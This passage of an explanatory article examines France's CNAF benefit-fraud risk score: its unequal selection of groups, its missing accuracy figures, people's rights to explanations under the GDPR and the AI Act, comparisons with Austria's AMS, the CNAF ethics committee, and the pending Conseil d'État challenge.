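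CNAF also argues that any method of choosing files to check puts pressure on somebody. Its score selects low earners more often than the well-off, but it selects people with no income less often than a random draw would, because someone with nothing to declare has less to get wrong. CNAF says that selecting the households with the highest benefits would mean more checks on people without income.

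Over-representation shows that a policy affects groups unequally, but not whether overpayments justify the difference. Suppose 60% of single mothers with the highest scores had a large overpayment, as did 60% of everyone else with such scores. A high score would then at least indicate the same risk for both groups. If the figure for single mothers were only 40%, the score would exaggerate their risk, much as AMAS exaggerated young women's chances of finding work. CNAF could estimate these percentages from its random audits. In its explanation, CNAF concludes that the differences are objectively justified but gives no figures by group.

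It also gives no figures for how well the model predicts. The headings skip from section 2 to section 4, and nothing in the text fills the gap. Without these figures, a reader can't compare the score with simpler ways of choosing files, so the question of necessity remains open. Once it has results from real use, CNAF plans to compare the score with a random draw and with picking the households that receive the highest benefits.

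The scale of the system is also open to argument. CNAF points out that the score led to 166,000 checks in 2024, less than 1% of the total, but 92% of all checks were automatic comparisons of data. The score led to between 6% and 7% of checks by staff and 46% of home visits. Its share may grow, because CNAF expects prefilled declarations to make many other checks unnecessary and plans to move staff to the checks that the score prompts.

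### What the law lets one person see

Few recipients will read an annex of odds ratios. What a person can usually demand is an explanation of their own case.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The February 2025 judgment on the Austrian phone customer required Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the company that produced her score, to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. The judges suggested that showing how much different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides what the person may see.

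This right is most secure when software makes the decision alone. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can count as the decision. The French associations rely on that judgment, while CNAF insists that its inspectors decide. In Austria, the AMS won with a similar argument about its advisers. An agency that keeps a person in the process may therefore have to explain less to the people affected, even if that person nearly always follows the score.

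Article 86 of the EU's AI Act closes part of this gap. It covers decisions that rely on high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, even if a human makes the final decision. If the decision has a significant adverse effect, the person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act as passed in 2024 set the article's start date as 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems. Those rules are in a different chapter, but they contain the definition of a high-risk system on which Article 86 depends. It is also debatable whether a plain logistic regression counts as an AI system under the Act. If it doesn't, an agency could avoid the duty to explain its decisions by choosing a readable model of this kind.

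American lenders must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But the official commentary on the rules doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

All these rights cover the reasons for one decision, not the policy's priorities. The applicant with a monthly income of €2,400 might learn from a letter that applicants lose 2 points if repayments exceed 30% of income, but would not learn that the rule turns away more people in the south or that the bank gave fairness a weight of 0.8.

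In the French case, the most important priority is in the choice of the model's target, not in any coefficient. CNAF trained the model to find people who received too much, not people who received too little, because about 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. This is a serious argument, but a quarter of the money that checks correct is owed to recipients, and a model with a different target would send inspectors to different homes. Even a perfect explanation of their own score would give a recipient no reason to ask about this choice.

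Freedom of information law can require public bodies, but not private banks, to disclose the policy itself. La Quadrature du Net used it in January 2026 to request the previous French model, which CNAF was still fighting in court to keep secret. People who want to use their individual rights can turn to Espace de droits, a website where French associations provide tools for requesting explanations and appealing.

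### Outcomes, readers and a forum

In Austria, publishing the coefficients started a needed public argument. Critics could see that the AMS had decided to count gender, citizenship and women's care duties, and the AMS had to defend those choices. To measure errors, however, researchers also needed records of who found work, which they obtained from a survey designed for another purpose. Their results appeared more than six years after the coefficients and covered only young people in one city.

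CNAF already has better outcome data than the Austrian researchers could use. If it published the audit results by group and score, outsiders could check its claim that the differences are justified. A table of overpayment rates for single mothers, foreign residents and others at each level of the score would not expose people's private lives, as publishing individual files would.

The French associations also acted quickly. Within fifteen days of CNAF publishing the model, their lawyer had put its odds ratios before the court, and the associations had found in the source code that some rules about children apply only above the age of 16. They had campaigned on earlier versions for years. La Quadrature du Net's 2023 report on the scoring led Couturier to ask the government, in the parliamentary question *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, about correcting the model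 and compensating recipients. Individual recipients could hardly have done this work, and most would not know they had a score.

An ethics committee within CNAF has advised on data and algorithms since March 2025. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025) lists a representative of user associations at the meeting on the model, along with outside experts, members of CNAF's board and staff. At a member's request, CNAF examined whether the variable on partners' employment discriminated directly, and concluded that it did not. The committee also helped choose what CNAF will monitor: which groups face more checks, how many checks there are, and how closely inspectors follow the score.

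The committee's largest effect may have been unintended. CNAF gave it the internal study of the highest scores. Some of the associations in the court case have seats on the committee, and they treated the study as a public document and submitted it as evidence. The study gave the court information that the published coefficients could not provide. Its use in court may also make CNAF more careful about what it shows the committee.

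CNAF says the committee helps it identify and reduce ethical risks, but doesn't mention any power to stop a model. The monitoring results "may" lead to corrections. According to CNAF's minutes, members asked in June 2025 about repeated checks on the same people. CNAF has since lengthened the minimum interval between two checks from 12 or 18 months to 24, but it attributes the change to the prefilled declarations and doesn't mention the committee.

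CNAF will monitor how often students and self-employed people face checks, and acknowledges that it is doing so because public criticism of the previous model drew attention to these groups. Prefilling income declarations may help recipients more than any change to the coefficients, since it prevents errors that would otherwise have to be found later. In April 2026, CNAF reported that people had accepted 96% of prefilled declarations without asking for changes.

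A court can order an agency to stop using a scoring model. The associations brought case 498440 in October 2024, after CNAF's director had not answered their request to end the scoring, which counts as a refusal in French law. The case was originally about the older model, but once CNAF had published the new one, the associations added a request to end its use from January 2026 if their other arguments failed. The trade union federation Solidaires, which supports the challenge, said on 20 January 2026 that the written stage would close at the end of that month and that it expected a hearing in the spring. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice, so that the answer would apply across Europe. CNAF was still using the new model in April.

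The Austrian judges ruled on whether advisers kept control, a test that does not depend on whether the score is accurate. In France, the discrimination claims require the Conseil d'État to consider whether the model is necessary and appropriate. To decide this, the judges would need to know how many overpayments the model finds that a simpler and less unequal method would miss.
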